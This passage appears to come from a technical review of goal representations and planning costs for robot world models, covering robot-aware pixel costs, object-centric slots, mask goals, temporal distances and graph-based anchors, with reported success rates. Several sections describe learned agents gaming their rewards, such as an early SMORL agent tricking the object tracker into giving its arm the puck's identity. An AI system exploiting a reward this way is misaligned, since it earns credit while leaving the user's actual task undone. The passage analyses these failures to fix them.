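c = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖.

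Here r̂ is the robot's predicted position and r_g is its position in the goal. The predicted image ô_w and the goal image o_w,g have the robot's pixels masked out. The designer sets the relative weight of hand and object by choosing λ, so it no longer depends on how many pixels each covers. When λ is zero, the hand's final position doesn't count.

In a simulated test with exact predictions, a robot had five actions to push one of three objects to a place 10 cm away. Over 100 trials, the object ended within 1 cm of its target 95% of the time with the robot-aware cost and 16% with the plain pixel cost. The goal images showed no robot, so the planner lowered the pixel cost by moving the arm out of view. A goal image with the arm in a plausible pose would have been a fairer test of the pixel cost.

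Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to transfer a skill from one robot to another. They trained their prediction models on a small WidowX200 arm and tested them on a simulated Fetch and a real Franka without further training. The robot-aware prediction model blacks out the robot and predicts only the rest of the scene. A push counted as a success if the object ended within 5 cm of its goal, and a pick-and-place trial counted if the object ended within 2.5 cm.

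| Prediction model | Cost | Fetch, pushing | Fetch, pick-and-place | Real Franka, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Ordinary | Robot-aware | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Robot-aware | Robot-aware | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 22 of 30 |

Without the robot-aware cost, the better prediction model made no difference. These rates measure actual task success, but they exaggerate what most users would gain, because with a new robot the pixel cost also counts the robot's appearance as error. When the same arm supplied the training data and did the task, the full robot-aware method succeeded in 92 of 100 pushes, compared with 86 for the ordinary model with the pixel cost.

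Masking the arm also lets a planner reduce the measured distance to the goal by hiding things behind the arm. In the made-up image, a misplaced puck adds 16 to the squared distance where it is and another 16 where it should be. If the masked arm covers either place, the total falls from 32 to 16, and if it covers both, the total is zero even though the puck is still off its target. Hu and colleagues recognised this danger but didn't see the behaviour in practice. They explain that the search was strong enough to find the true solution, which scored better. A second camera makes hiding harder, and adding one raised pick-and-place success on the Fetch from 8 to 14 out of 20.

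The robot-aware cost still compares pixels, so it also stays flat until the puck begins to overlap its target. A cost that compares positions or good encodings of the object doesn't have this flat region.

### One object at a time

ROLL puts everything movable into one code, which becomes awkward when the table holds several pucks. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) gives each object its own vector. Its method, SMORL, uses SCALOR, an existing video model that learns without labels to divide a scene into objects. SCALOR describes each object by its appearance (z_what), its position and size (z_where), and a number for its depth.

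For each practice episode, SMORL picks one of the objects it has detected and draws a new location for it. The reward finds the object in the current view whose appearance is closest to the goal's and returns

r = −‖z_where − z_where,goal‖.

At test time, SCALOR turns the goal photograph into a list of objects with target locations. The agent works on one object for a fixed number of steps, moves to the next that isn't in place, and keeps cycling until it has placed them all or time runs out. SCALOR also detects the arm as an object, so SMORL separates the arm from the pucks but may still include it in the goals.

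Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit on camera images with one and two pucks, measuring the average true distance between the pucks and their targets at the end of an episode. When the pucks always started in the same places, SMORL did about as well as the better of the other two methods. When the pucks started in random places, it did significantly better than both. With two pucks and twice the usual training, SMORL was still improving after a million steps, while RIG had made no progress.

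The researchers tested SMORL with three and four pucks only by using true positions in place of images. The comparison agent, which had to bring all the pucks to their targets at once, matched SMORL with two pucks but failed to rearrange any with three or four, while SMORL could still move them. Both agents were given true positions, so SMORL's advantage must come from how it divides up the goal and processes the objects. The result doesn't show that SMORL's image encoder works with four pucks. Even with one or two, SMORL did significantly worse from images than an agent with true positions, which the researchers attribute partly to hidden and misdetected objects.

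The copied-pose failure reappeared in an early version of SMORL. SCALOR tracks each object from frame to frame by giving it an identity, which the reward used to find the goal object. SCALOR assumes that two objects can't be in the same place, but in a flat image an arm can be directly over a puck. The agent learned to hold its arm above the puck until SCALOR assigned the puck's identity to the arm. It then moved the arm to the target and received the reward, while the puck stayed where it had started.

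The researchers therefore switched to matching by appearance. If nothing in view looks enough like the goal object, the agent receives a fixed penalty, which discourages it from hiding the puck. This penalty has to be larger than the one for an ordinary misplacement, or the agent could improve its score by hiding a distant puck. Matching by appearance also can't distinguish between two identical pucks.

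### Slots in recent world models

Many newer systems divide the scene with *slot attention*. The encoder produces a small set of vectors, called slots, which compete to represent each part of the image, so that ideally each slot represents one object. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) builds a latent world model on four slots with 128 numbers each. On a task with two cubes, the slots hold the background, the gripper and each cube. The goal still contains the robot, but the robot has one slot out of four, however many pixels it covers. The slots may not have equal weight, because some may vary more than others.

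The order of the slots can differ between two images, so the planner has to pair them before comparing them. Suppose each slot is a single number, the predicted slots are 1 and 5, and the goal slots are 5.2 and 1.1. In that order, the squared distance is 32.85, although the scenes are nearly the same. Slot-MPC uses Hungarian matching, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, here 0.05.

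The pairing with the smallest total distance may be the wrong one. Suppose a red cube at position 0 and a blue cube at position 10 have to swap places. Each slot contains a colour (red 0, blue 1) and a position. If the program pairs red with red and blue with blue, the squared distance is 100 + 100 = 200. If it pairs each cube with the goal cube of the other colour, the positions agree and the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The planner would use the smaller distance and treat the unfinished task as nearly done. SMORL's rule would avoid this error because it matches by appearance alone.

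Spieler and colleagues measured true task success over 50 episodes per task, with a goal image of the completed task. They used two Meta-World tasks and two harder ones, stacking cubes and putting a square nut on a rod. The planner starts from actions suggested by a policy trained on demonstrations and refines them by gradient descent.

| Version | Button press | Lever pull | Stack | Square nut |
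|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| One code for the whole scene | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Slots, policy only, no planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Slots, planning without the policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DINO-WM had no policy to start from, and Slot-MPC also failed on the two harder tasks without one, so comparing them doesn't test object-based goals. The version with one code for the whole scene is a better control. Compared with that version, slots helped a lot on the harder tasks and hardly at all on the others. But the policy also reads the slots, and it achieved most of the success on its own. Planning towards the goal slots added 6 percentage points (three episodes) on stacking and 4 (two episodes) on the nut task. The results therefore support using slots as policy input more than using slot distance to measure success.

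On the Meta-World tasks, Slot-MPC often came visually close to the goal without pressing the button all the way, or slipped off the lever. Separating the objects doesn't help much when success and failure differ by a few millimetres in the position of the same object. Evidence from other slot models is also mixed. Spieler and colleagues note that a concurrent slot-based world model, tested on Push-T, did not match DINO-WM.

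The division into slots can itself go wrong. In *EC-Diffuser* (2024), which learns to move several objects from demonstrations, a slot model occasionally put two neighbouring objects into one slot, which leaves neither object with a separate goal. On FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen, however, *EC-Diffuser* scored higher with slots (3.34) than with its usual object encoder (3.03).

Small objects are especially likely to be missed because Slot-MPC's encoder learns by reconstructing the image, as a VAE does. When Spieler and colleagues compared the slots' outlines instead of their codes, the background and larger objects dominated the cost, and success fell to 30% on stacking and 10% on the nut task. If no slot represents an object, the goal doesn't include it, and changing the distance measure can't fix that.

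### Masks as goals

A pretrained object detector can replace a module that discovers objects by itself. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026) uses no goal photograph. At every step, a program draws a white box on a black image where the target object appears in the current camera view, and the policy receives this mask along with the camera view. The mask has the same form for a banana and a toy duck, so the policy can pursue objects it has never seen.

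The mask can also supply the reward. The camera sits near the robot's hand, so the box grows as the hand approaches. If R′ is the fraction of the picture that the box covers, the reward is

R = 2 / (1 + exp(−10R′)) − 1.

A box that covers 5% of the picture earns 0.24, and one that covers 20% earns 0.76.

In simulation, agents with mask goals reached the target in 99.9% of trials, both for training objects and for new ones. Agents given the target's true 3D position succeeded in about 99%. This is true success, but the task was easy because the hand only had to come within 10 cm of the object and didn't have to move it. The simulator provided both the masks and the distance-based reward used to train these agents. In a separate comparison, agents trained with the mask-size reward learned to reach about equally well.

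A harder test required a simulated arm to lift an object 30 cm. The agent earned the mask reward only when the object was between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged it to line up a grasp. Nine of eleven training runs with the mask reward exceeded 90% success, compared with two of eleven runs in which the agent received the target's 3D position and a distance reward. In the failed runs, the arm hovered near the object without grasping it. All the agents also received rewards for touching and lifting the object, so the mask didn't have to define success by itself.

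Shahriar and colleagues had mixed results with the detector Grounding DINO on real robots. They trained a policy in simulation with perfect masks, then ran it on a real arm with Grounding DINO's masks. It came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with new ones. But when they trained an agent from scratch on another real arm with Grounding DINO's masks, the detector often marked things that weren't the target. The agent pursued reward from these false detections and failed to reach the objects. With a different detector, Detic, the same system learned to reach them within 60,000 steps.

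The two robots had different cameras and objects, so the detector may have made fewer mistakes in one setting. Training probably mattered too. The policy from simulation had already learned what to do with a correct mask, and occasional errors only disrupted its behavior. The agent that learned from scratch could learn to return to views that produced a false mask.

### Object goals against whole-scene goals

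Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues compared the two kinds of goal more directly in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024). Their world model, FOCUS, encodes the whole scene and extracts a separate code for each object. It learns to do this from images with the objects already segmented. The reward is the cosine similarity between the object's current code and its code in the goal image. For comparison, they trained agents whose reward was the cosine similarity between whole-scene codes, a method from an earlier system called LEXA.

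In one task, Reacher, the arm has to reach a location, and in the other three it has to move a cube. The simulator made the goal images by placing the cube directly at its target. The whole-scene reward did best on Reacher, where only the arm moves. It failed on the cube tasks because the agent matched the arm in the picture, and the object-specific reward did better. This is expected if the arm dominates whole-scene codes. However, the score counted only the cube's distance from its target, which favors an agent that doesn't also have to match the arm's pose.

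Ferraro and colleagues report exact scores for goals given as coordinates, which a small network converts into an object code. The score is exp(−d/D), where d is the final distance from the target and D is the target's distance from the origin of the workspace. The cube starts near the origin, so leaving it untouched earns about 0.37. On the task of moving a cube across a table, FOCUS scored 0.73 with the object-specific reward and 0.35 without it, which is no better than leaving the cube alone. On Meta-World's pick-and-place task, even the object-specific version scored only 0.43. Its scores were about 10% lower when goals were given as pictures instead of coordinates.

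Both versions of FOCUS represent objects separately, so a separate representation wasn't enough. The version that scored 0.35 received the target's coordinates only as part of its general input. The world model barely encoded them, because three numbers contribute little to a reconstruction loss that also includes thousands of pixels. When Ferraro and colleagues instead drew the target in the image as a coloured marker, agents could learn Reacher, but the model struggled to represent markers less than 5 pixels wide.

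### When the hand matters

An object-only goal can be met with the hand in any final position. If success also depends on the hand, as in Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, this creates false positives.

The hand's position can also matter on the way to the goal. Hu and colleagues set λ to zero for pushing, but for pick-and-place, scoring the hand's position too helped. They gave the planner three goals in turn, for grasping, lifting and placing, and chose λ so that the hand and the scene contributed about equally to the score. With the hand's term alone, the robot ignored the block.

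A goal that contains only the object makes grasping hard because nothing the robot does changes the object's position until the hand touches it, so every plan that ends before contact gets the same score. A learning agent can get past this stage if it sometimes bumps into the object by accident, but a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may have nothing to guide it. Several of the successful tests made contact easy. In one of ROLL's hurdle tasks, the hand starts 4 cm from the puck. In the simulated pushing tests of *Know Thyself*, the researchers placed the gripper behind the block, to within about a centimetre, before each trial.

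The scoring function that Sakib and colleagues trained for Meta-World avoids the flat stretch because the score rises as the hand approaches the object. The hand's position counts only while the hand still has to reach the object, and its pose in the goal picture never counts.

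## Distances based on time, and nearer targets

A goal that contains only the object gives a robot no guidance until its hand touches it. Another remedy keeps the whole goal image but bases the reward on time instead of visual similarity, using the number of steps the agent needs to get from its current view to the goal image.

Suppose the hand moves 2 cm per step, the puck is 10 cm from its target, and the hand's position in the goal picture is 20 cm from both the puck and the target. An agent that has copied the arm pose without touching the puck still needs about 25 steps: 10 to reach the puck, 5 to push it and 10 to return. An agent that has placed the puck but stopped 30 cm from the pictured hand position needs 15. So the step count ranks these two states correctly for a user who wants the puck moved, while a pixel distance ranks them in reverse. The count also falls as the hand approaches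 the puck, even though the hand is leaving its pictured position and the puck hasn't moved.

The distance d(s, g) is the length of the shortest action sequence from s to g. It can depend on direction. For example, a robot may knock a puck off the table in five steps and have no way to get it back. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, point out that no symmetric distance, including the latent distance, can represent such cases exactly.

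They also prove that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a latent distance is useful for planning. Take an encoder E, a predictor h and any invertible matrix A. The encoder A·E(s) and the predictor A·h(A⁻¹z, a) predict just as well as the originals, but the distances between codes can change. For example, A can stretch the coordinate that holds the puck's position, which makes a puck error count for more. LeWorldModel's Gaussian loss discourages such stretching, so the argument applies most directly to encoders trained without a loss of this kind.

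Researchers train a network to estimate d(s, g) because it can't be calculated directly from a pair of images. This estimate is called a *temporal distance*.

### Early temporal distances

Recordings provide training data without manual labeling, since the number of steps between two frames of the same episode is known. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) alternates between estimating how long the current policy takes to get from one state to another and improving the policy, using the negative of that estimate as the reward. A better policy takes more direct routes, so the next estimate comes closer to the shortest time.

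This doesn't work as well with a fixed set of random movements, because the gap between two frames then measures how long the robot wandered. Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, used Q-learning instead, which can piece together short routes from poor recordings. The reward is 1 when the next image is identical to the goal image, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Under the best policy,

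Q(s, a, g) = γ^d, so d = log_γ Q,

where d is the number of steps that remain after action a. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a Q of 0.35 corresponds to about ten steps.

Tian and colleagues expected the network to rely too much on the arm, because the arm's position is a strong clue to how far apart two images are in time. They therefore added training goals from other recordings in which the arm had nearly the same joint angles. The network can't tell the images in such a pair apart by the arm, but the objects are usually in different places. Finding these pairs requires the robot's joint readings but no object positions.

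They tested the distance on simulated pushing tasks, judging success by the objects alone. With the same planner and video prediction model, it did better than a VAE distance and a direct regression on elapsed time. The matched-arm goals helped most on hard tasks, where the robot had to push an object and then withdraw its arm. On a real robot, the full method closed a drawer in 7 of 10 trials, while a planner with a pixel cost never closed it. Matching the arm's pictured position was not enough to close this drawer. The full method opened the drawer in 8 of 10 trials, and the pixel-cost planner opened it in 5. However, the extra goals made the planner less precise at positioning the arm itself.

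### LEXA's two rewards

In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison between visual and temporal rewards. Their agent, LEXA, learns a world model from images and trains two policies inside it. The explorer looks for states where several copies of the predictor disagree, which suggests the agent hasn't learned about those states yet. The achiever practises reaching images from the agent's past experience. At test time, a user supplies a goal image and the achiever tries to reach it without further training.

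The achiever can use either of two rewards. The cosine reward is

r = (s_t · s_g) / (‖s_t‖ ‖s_g‖),

where s_t is the world model's internal state and s_g is the state inferred from the goal image. It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

For the temporal reward, a network d_ω takes two image embeddings from the same imagined rollout, k steps apart, and learns to output

d_ω(ê_t, ê_{t+k}) ≈ k/H,

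where H is the length of a rollout. If H were 15, two images 3 steps apart would have a target of 0.2. Pairs from one rollout never show the network a goal that is out of reach, so a tenth of the training pairs combine images from different rollouts and have the maximum distance, 1, as their target. The reward is

r = −d_ω(ê_t, e_g),

where e_g is the embedding of the goal image. The network always trains on the achiever's latest imagined rollouts, so its estimates should approach the shortest times as the achiever improves.

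Mendonca and colleagues argue that the cosine reward heavily weights the robot's position, which is easy to match, and so produces policies that ignore objects. A temporal distance should give the arm's position little weight, because even a large arm movement takes only a few steps.

They tested this in four simulated environments. In RoboKitchen, an arm operates objects such as a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet. RoboBins has an arm, two blocks and two bins. Walker and Quadruped have no objects, and the robot has to hold a body pose shown in an image. The table shows the percentage of test goals achieved at the end of an episode, averaged over three training runs. It includes dynamical distance learning and Skew-Fit for comparison.

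| Environment | LEXA, cosine | LEXA, temporal | Dynamical distance learning | Skew-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | 6.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| RoboBins | 45.8 | 69.4 | 35.4 | 15.8 |
| Quadruped | 56.1 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| Walker | 73.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

The temporal reward did better when the robot had to move objects, and the cosine reward did better when the goal involved only the robot's body. In RoboBins, most of the difference came from tasks with two blocks. Both versions of LEXA have the same kind of world model and explorer, so this is good evidence that the reward caused the difference. Mendonca and colleagues attribute the low scores of dynamical distance learning to poor exploration, so those scores aren't evidence against temporal distances.

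The object tests somewhat favour the temporal reward. A RoboBins object task counts as a success when every block is within 10 cm of its goal position, wherever the arm ends up, so the criterion does not penalise a reward that neglects the arm.

### A temporal distance that ignored the objects

Sakib and colleagues found a case where the argument about quick arm movements fails. They tested TEMPO, a temporal distance other researchers had proposed a month earlier, on the six Meta-World object tasks where the released planner's latent distance had never succeeded. TEMPO didn't succeed either, and they say its estimates still depend mostly on how long the arm takes to travel.

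They also tried several other costs on the same frozen DINOv2 features, again with exact predictions from the simulator.

| Planning cost | Average success on six object tasks | Drawer-close | Reach-wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released latent distance | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| TEMPO temporal distance | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| State readout trained with true labels | 11% | 100% | 58% |
| Image-only "reach-then-change" cost | 6% | 83% | 67% |
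| Progress cost, one round of training | 56% | 100% | 92% |
| Progress cost, two rounds of training | 68% | 100% | 83% |

The progress cost is the learned scoring function that guides the hand to the object and then the object to its goal. It trains on states the planner itself visited, so it can learn from the errors the search finds. The average result doesn't show how much success varied between tasks. The second round raised success on the button task from 25% to 83% but cut it on drawer-open from 83% to 25%. The cost works only with exact predictions, so it doesn't yet give a working planner.

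TEMPO's estimates may be poor in this setting for reasons besides too much weight on the arm. If that were its only fault, TEMPO should do well on reach-wall, which only requires positioning the arm, but it solved less than half as many episodes there as the latent distance did.

LEXA and the TEMPO test differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. LEXA keeps retraining its distance on the rollouts of a policy that is learning to move objects. It also trains on pairs from different rollouts, many of which probably show the objects in different places. Mendonca and colleagues found these pairs important for the hardest tasks. If a network mostly sees an arm and an object moving together, it can predict the elapsed time from the arm alone, as Tian and colleagues had feared. The argument about quick arm movements applies to the true shortest time, which a network that estimates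 time from the arm doesn't measure.

LEXA and the Meta-World planner also use their distances differently. LEXA's achiever has a learned value function that adds up rewards far into the future, so it can accept temporarily lower rewards while the arm goes to fetch a block. The Meta-World planner scores only the last frame of a short plan. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

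Other results from 2026 don't settle whether time-based distances help on tasks involving objects. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to estimate the number of steps remaining to a goal, then replaced LeWorldModel's latent distance with this estimate and kept the same CEM search.

| Task | Latent distance | Estimated steps to goal |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% |
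| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| OGBench-Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| OGBench-Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Reacher | 98.7% | 88.0% |

The estimate helped with the cube but hurt performance on Reacher, where the goal is entirely the arm's pose. This pattern resembles LEXA's. The cube scores need careful interpretation because a robot that does nothing scores 56.0% at 25 steps and 45.3% at 100. With a different world model, PLDM, the estimate slightly lowered success on the distant TwoRoom goals, from 52.0% to 49.3%.

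*Progress-JEPA* (2026) makes the opposite choice for both tasks, using a temporal cost on TwoRoom and Reacher but keeping the latent distance on Push-T and OGBench-Cube. Yu's *Time-to-Goal* (2026) reports that a temporal cost raised LeWorldModel's average success on four navigation and manipulation benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%. All these studies support using time-based costs in at least some mazes, but they differ on whether such costs help with manipulating objects.

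### Places behind a wall that look close

A maze has no object for the agent to neglect, but an image distance can still mislead it. A dot just behind a wall looks almost the same in an image as a dot just in front of it, although the route between the two positions may be long.

Singh compared latent distance with true distance on TwoRoom, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel to encode pictures of 7,140 pairs of positions. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.6 for those 80 to 100 units apart, then levelled off and fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Over all pairs, the correlation between the two distances was only 0.43. At long range, moving away from the goal can therefore lower the planner's cost. With goals 100 steps ahead, the planner failed in 37 of 50 episodes, and in 26 of those it finished farther from the goal than it had started.

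Singh built two new objectives for the search to minimize, leaving the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. One was the straight-line distance between dot positions decoded by a linear probe (R² 0.992). The other used a small network trained to predict how many frames separate two images from the same recording.

| Planning cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall relative to the same room | Goals reached, 100 steps ahead |
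|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Temporal distance | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The temporal distance estimates straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions do, yet it gave the best planning. Straight-line distance is the wrong quantity to estimate when there is a wall. If two points are 10 units apart, directly across the wall from each other, and the door is 40 units further along, the shortest route between them is about 81 units. Even an exact measure of straight-line distance does not guide the planner toward the door. The temporal distance is 24% larger for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in one room with the same straight-line distance, because dots in the recordings take longer to get from one room to the other.

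Replacing the latent distance with either alternative produced most of the gain. The further gain from 88% to 98% is less certain because it is only five episodes out of 50. On LeWorldModel's released weights, decoded positions instead worked better than the temporal distance. The agent reached 70% of the goals with decoded positions, 34% with the temporal distance and 14% with the latent distance. The predictor there is less accurate, and a linear readout is less affected by its errors than a network is.

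You et al. found the same fault by mapping the latent cost over the whole TwoRoom arena. In one example, the cost had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest route within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole arena. They suggest that the encodings lie on a curved surface, so a straight line between two codes can cut across a fold and be shorter than any route along the surface.

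The proposed remedy, the Neighborhood Graph Cost, measures distance along this surface. It links each encoded training image to its nearest neighbours and adds up the latent distances along the shortest chain of links from the predicted outcome to the goal. It uses the direct latent distance only for very close pairs. The graph has no information about time, but because each link is short, a long chain usually means a long route.

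The table gives success rates at the longest distances tested, 75 steps on TwoRoom and 100 on the others. The middle column shows a control that uses the same graph points but measures straight-line distances between them.

| Task | Latent distance | Graph points, straight lines | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
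| Push-T | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

The control rules out that the graph helps only by keeping the search near familiar images. In a smaller test with exact predictions from the simulator, searches using the latent distance reached only 19% of the TwoRoom goals, while those using the graph distance reached all of them, so prediction errors don't explain the gap. The graph distance helped less on tasks with objects, where it solved 74% of cube episodes and 36% of Push-T episodes even with exact predictions. You and colleagues point out that a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. A graph that links similar images can join these two states.

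A cost can also be learned from the order of events, without counting steps. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) added a small network to a frozen encoder and trained the network to give later images on a successful route a lower cost than earlier ones. They started with positions near the goal, where the original cost already worked, and gradually moved outwards. In a two-room maze, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 episodes, and from 6 to 24 of 25 for goals in the opposite room. The method needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal. It also needs starting positions all around the goal, and their number grows quickly when a scene contains movable objects.

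### Aiming at a nearer picture

All these methods change the distance. Sakib and colleagues got their best Meta-World result by keeping the released latent distance and changing the goal image. Their planner always aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the test episode, instead of the final frame. With exact predictions, it solved 65 of the 72 object episodes this way, compared with none when it used the final image.

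This works even though the arm still affects the distance more than the object does. With the final image of an opened drawer as the target, the planner failed because it copied the arm's pose, which the arm can reach through empty air. The intermediate frames show the arm at the handle and then moving back with it. If the arm matches these poses in order, it follows the demonstrator's path and pulls the drawer along.

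The arm can nearly match each pose and still miss the object, which may be why success was only 50% on the pushing task. The test also used a demonstration of the same episode the robot had to solve, which a robot wouldn't normally have. Sakib and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound.

### Finding the nearer picture automatically

The practical method, Graph Anchors, searches the recordings used to train the world model for intermediate targets. It excludes the test episodes and requires no retraining.

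1. The program encodes every fifth frame of the recordings. It links each of these frames to the next one in the same recording.
2. It also links frames to their closest matches in other recordings, provided the latent distance is no larger than a typical five-step movement. The latent distance is reliable at such short range.
3. To act, the agent finds the recorded frames most similar to its current view and to the goal image, and computes the shortest path between them. A frame a few moves along this path becomes the target, called an *anchor*.
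4. CEM searches for a plan as before, but scores each candidate by how close it comes to the anchor at any point. The agent only has to pass through the anchor, so a plan shouldn't lose credit for going further.
5. The agent carries out the plan or part of it, takes a new picture and chooses a new anchor.

The short range matters because image distance quickly becomes a less reliable guide as the goal gets farther away. On a medium-sized PointMaze, LeWorldModel's distance ordered neighbouring states correctly 99% of the time one link from the goal, but only 59% of the time six links away. Five other image representations, including raw pixels, lost accuracy similarly. With anchors six links ahead, success on goals 200 steps away rose from 13% to 85%.

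Push-T needed a further change. Links between recordings join frames that look alike, but a typical jump across one moves the block 22 pixels without a push, so a path with many jumps is impossible to carry out. Sakib and colleagues therefore weighted each jump as heavily as three recorded moves, so that paths mostly follow continuous pushes, and placed the anchor only two recorded moves ahead. On goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 5% of episodes, compared with 30% using the maze settings and 71% using the new settings. In another comparison, with anchors three moves ahead, the heavier weighting of jumps raised success from 30% to 72%, so the shorter range alone doesn't explain the gain.

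They also ran their own version of the graph cost from You and colleagues on these Push-T goals. It ordered states by the block's progress more accurately than Graph Anchors did (0.72 against 0.65) but succeeded in only 11% of episodes. In two-thirds of the links on its paths, the block moved more than 15 pixels with no recorded push. A distance can therefore rank states fairly well and still give the planner a route that the robot can't follow.

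Graph Anchors depends on recordings that cover the route, but they don't have to be expert demonstrations. On the medium maze, a graph built from random movements gave 90% success, and one built from 1% of the usual recordings still gave 63%. Removing the links between recordings cut success there from 86% to 6%. If the graph contains no path to the goal, the planner goes back to aiming at the final image.

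Recorded routes help less when the task depends on a precise grasp. On OGBench-Cube, with goals 150 steps away, success rose only from 19% to 39%. In 15 of 40 failures with the maze settings, the gripper never touched the cube. The user also has to choose settings that suit the task. The settings that worked on Push-T reached only 13% of the distant goals in the largest maze, compared with 87% for the maze settings.

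## Encoders trained on what the task depends on

Another remedy keeps the whole goal image and the ordinary latent distance, but trains the encoder with information about the task. This is meant to make the distance depend more on the quantities that decide success. Some methods need only recordings of the robot, others need a person to compare images, and the most demanding need measured positions for every training frame.

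### Training on the difference from the goal

Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020) trained the model in *Goal-Aware Prediction* only on unlabeled recordings of random movements. It has to reconstruct only the difference between the goal image and the current one, s_g − s_t, whereas a world model that learns by reconstruction normally has to reproduce the whole next image, including everything that won't move.

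The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into one code. A decoder turns this code into the difference between the two images, and a predictor forecasts how the code changes under an action. Training uses 30-step clips, with the last frame of each clip as its goal. If a mug stands in the same place in both images, its pixels cancel out in the difference, so the code can omit it. The difference also shrinks as the scene approaches the goal, which makes states near the goal the easiest to predict.

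Accuracy matters most for good plans. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and any plan whose true cost is within ε of the best is acceptable. The planner will choose an acceptable plan if it misjudges the best plan by less than ε and each unacceptable plan i by less than

(cᵢ − c_best) − ε.

If the best plan has a true cost of 2 and ε is 1, the planner can tolerate an error of almost 9 for a plan with a true cost of 12, but less than 1 for a plan with a true cost of 4.

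Over 1,000 random action sequences in a simulated scene with three blocks, the goal-aware model had the highest average prediction error of the models compared, but on the ten sequences with the lowest true cost, it had by far the lowest error. The researchers also tested four tasks with 200 trials each, judging success by the true positions of the blocks or the angle of a door. The goal-aware model beat RIG and the other methods on all four tasks, by 10 to 20 percentage points on three.

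This method ignores whatever the goal leaves unchanged, but the arm's position usually changes too. In the made-up image from earlier, a displaced arm changes 800 pixels of the difference image and a displaced puck changes 32, so training still pushes the encoder to represent the arm far more than the puck. Nair, Savarese and Finn also expect the model to represent changing light and moving distractors. They think a person would probably have to indicate which variations matter.

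Recorded actions provide another signal that needs no labels. An *inverse-dynamics* loss trains a small network to predict, from the encodings of two frames, which action the robot took between them. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) adds such a loss to LeWorldModel. But the arm's own movement usually reveals the action, so this loss does little directly to make the encoder represent an object that the arm isn't touching.

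### Comparisons on named factors

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, used slightly more human input. A person compared two images to answer questions such as which one showed the door opened wider. Each question concerned one named factor, such as the door's angle, an object's x-coordinate or the brightness of the light.

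A generator network learns to turn random codes into pairs of images that a second network can't distinguish from real labelled pairs. The labels tie each named factor to its own number in the code. An encoder then learns to recover the code from a generated image. The user specifies the set I of factors that matter for the tasks, and the reward becomes

r = −‖e_I(s′) − z_g‖²,

where e_I(s′) contains only those numbers from the encoding of the new image s′, and z_g contains the same numbers for the goal. For a pushing task they are the object's two coordinates. The hand's position then has no effect on the reward if the encoder has separated the factors properly.

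Lee and colleagues tested this method on RIG's simulated tasks, adding extra objects, changing light and random colours. Agents trained with it learned faster than those trained with RIG or Skew-Fit, especially in the more complex scenes. The researchers also measured how well single numbers in each code correlated with true positions. With three objects on the table, the highest correlation for any number in the VAE's code was 0.95 with the hand's x-coordinate but only 0.12 with an object's. For the encoder trained on comparisons, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.96. This test would miss a position that the VAE had spread over several numbers, but the contrast between hand and object fits the neglect of small objects described earlier.

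About 1,024 labelled pairs were generally enough, and the agents did well even without labels for irrelevant factors such as lighting. The encoder tolerated 5% wrong labels but got noticeably worse at 10%. On human-labelled photographs of a real robot with five blocks, most correlations were between 0.6 and 0.75.

When Lee and colleagues gave Skew-Fit the new distance but kept its old way of choosing practice goals, it improved only slightly, and only on the harder tasks. Much of the new method's gain therefore came from practising more useful goals. They also trained Skew-Fit's VAE to predict the exact value of each factor. This version did worse than the method based on comparisons, although its labels were more precise. Its reward still used the whole code, including the irrelevant factors.

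### Recovering the quantities in the success criterion

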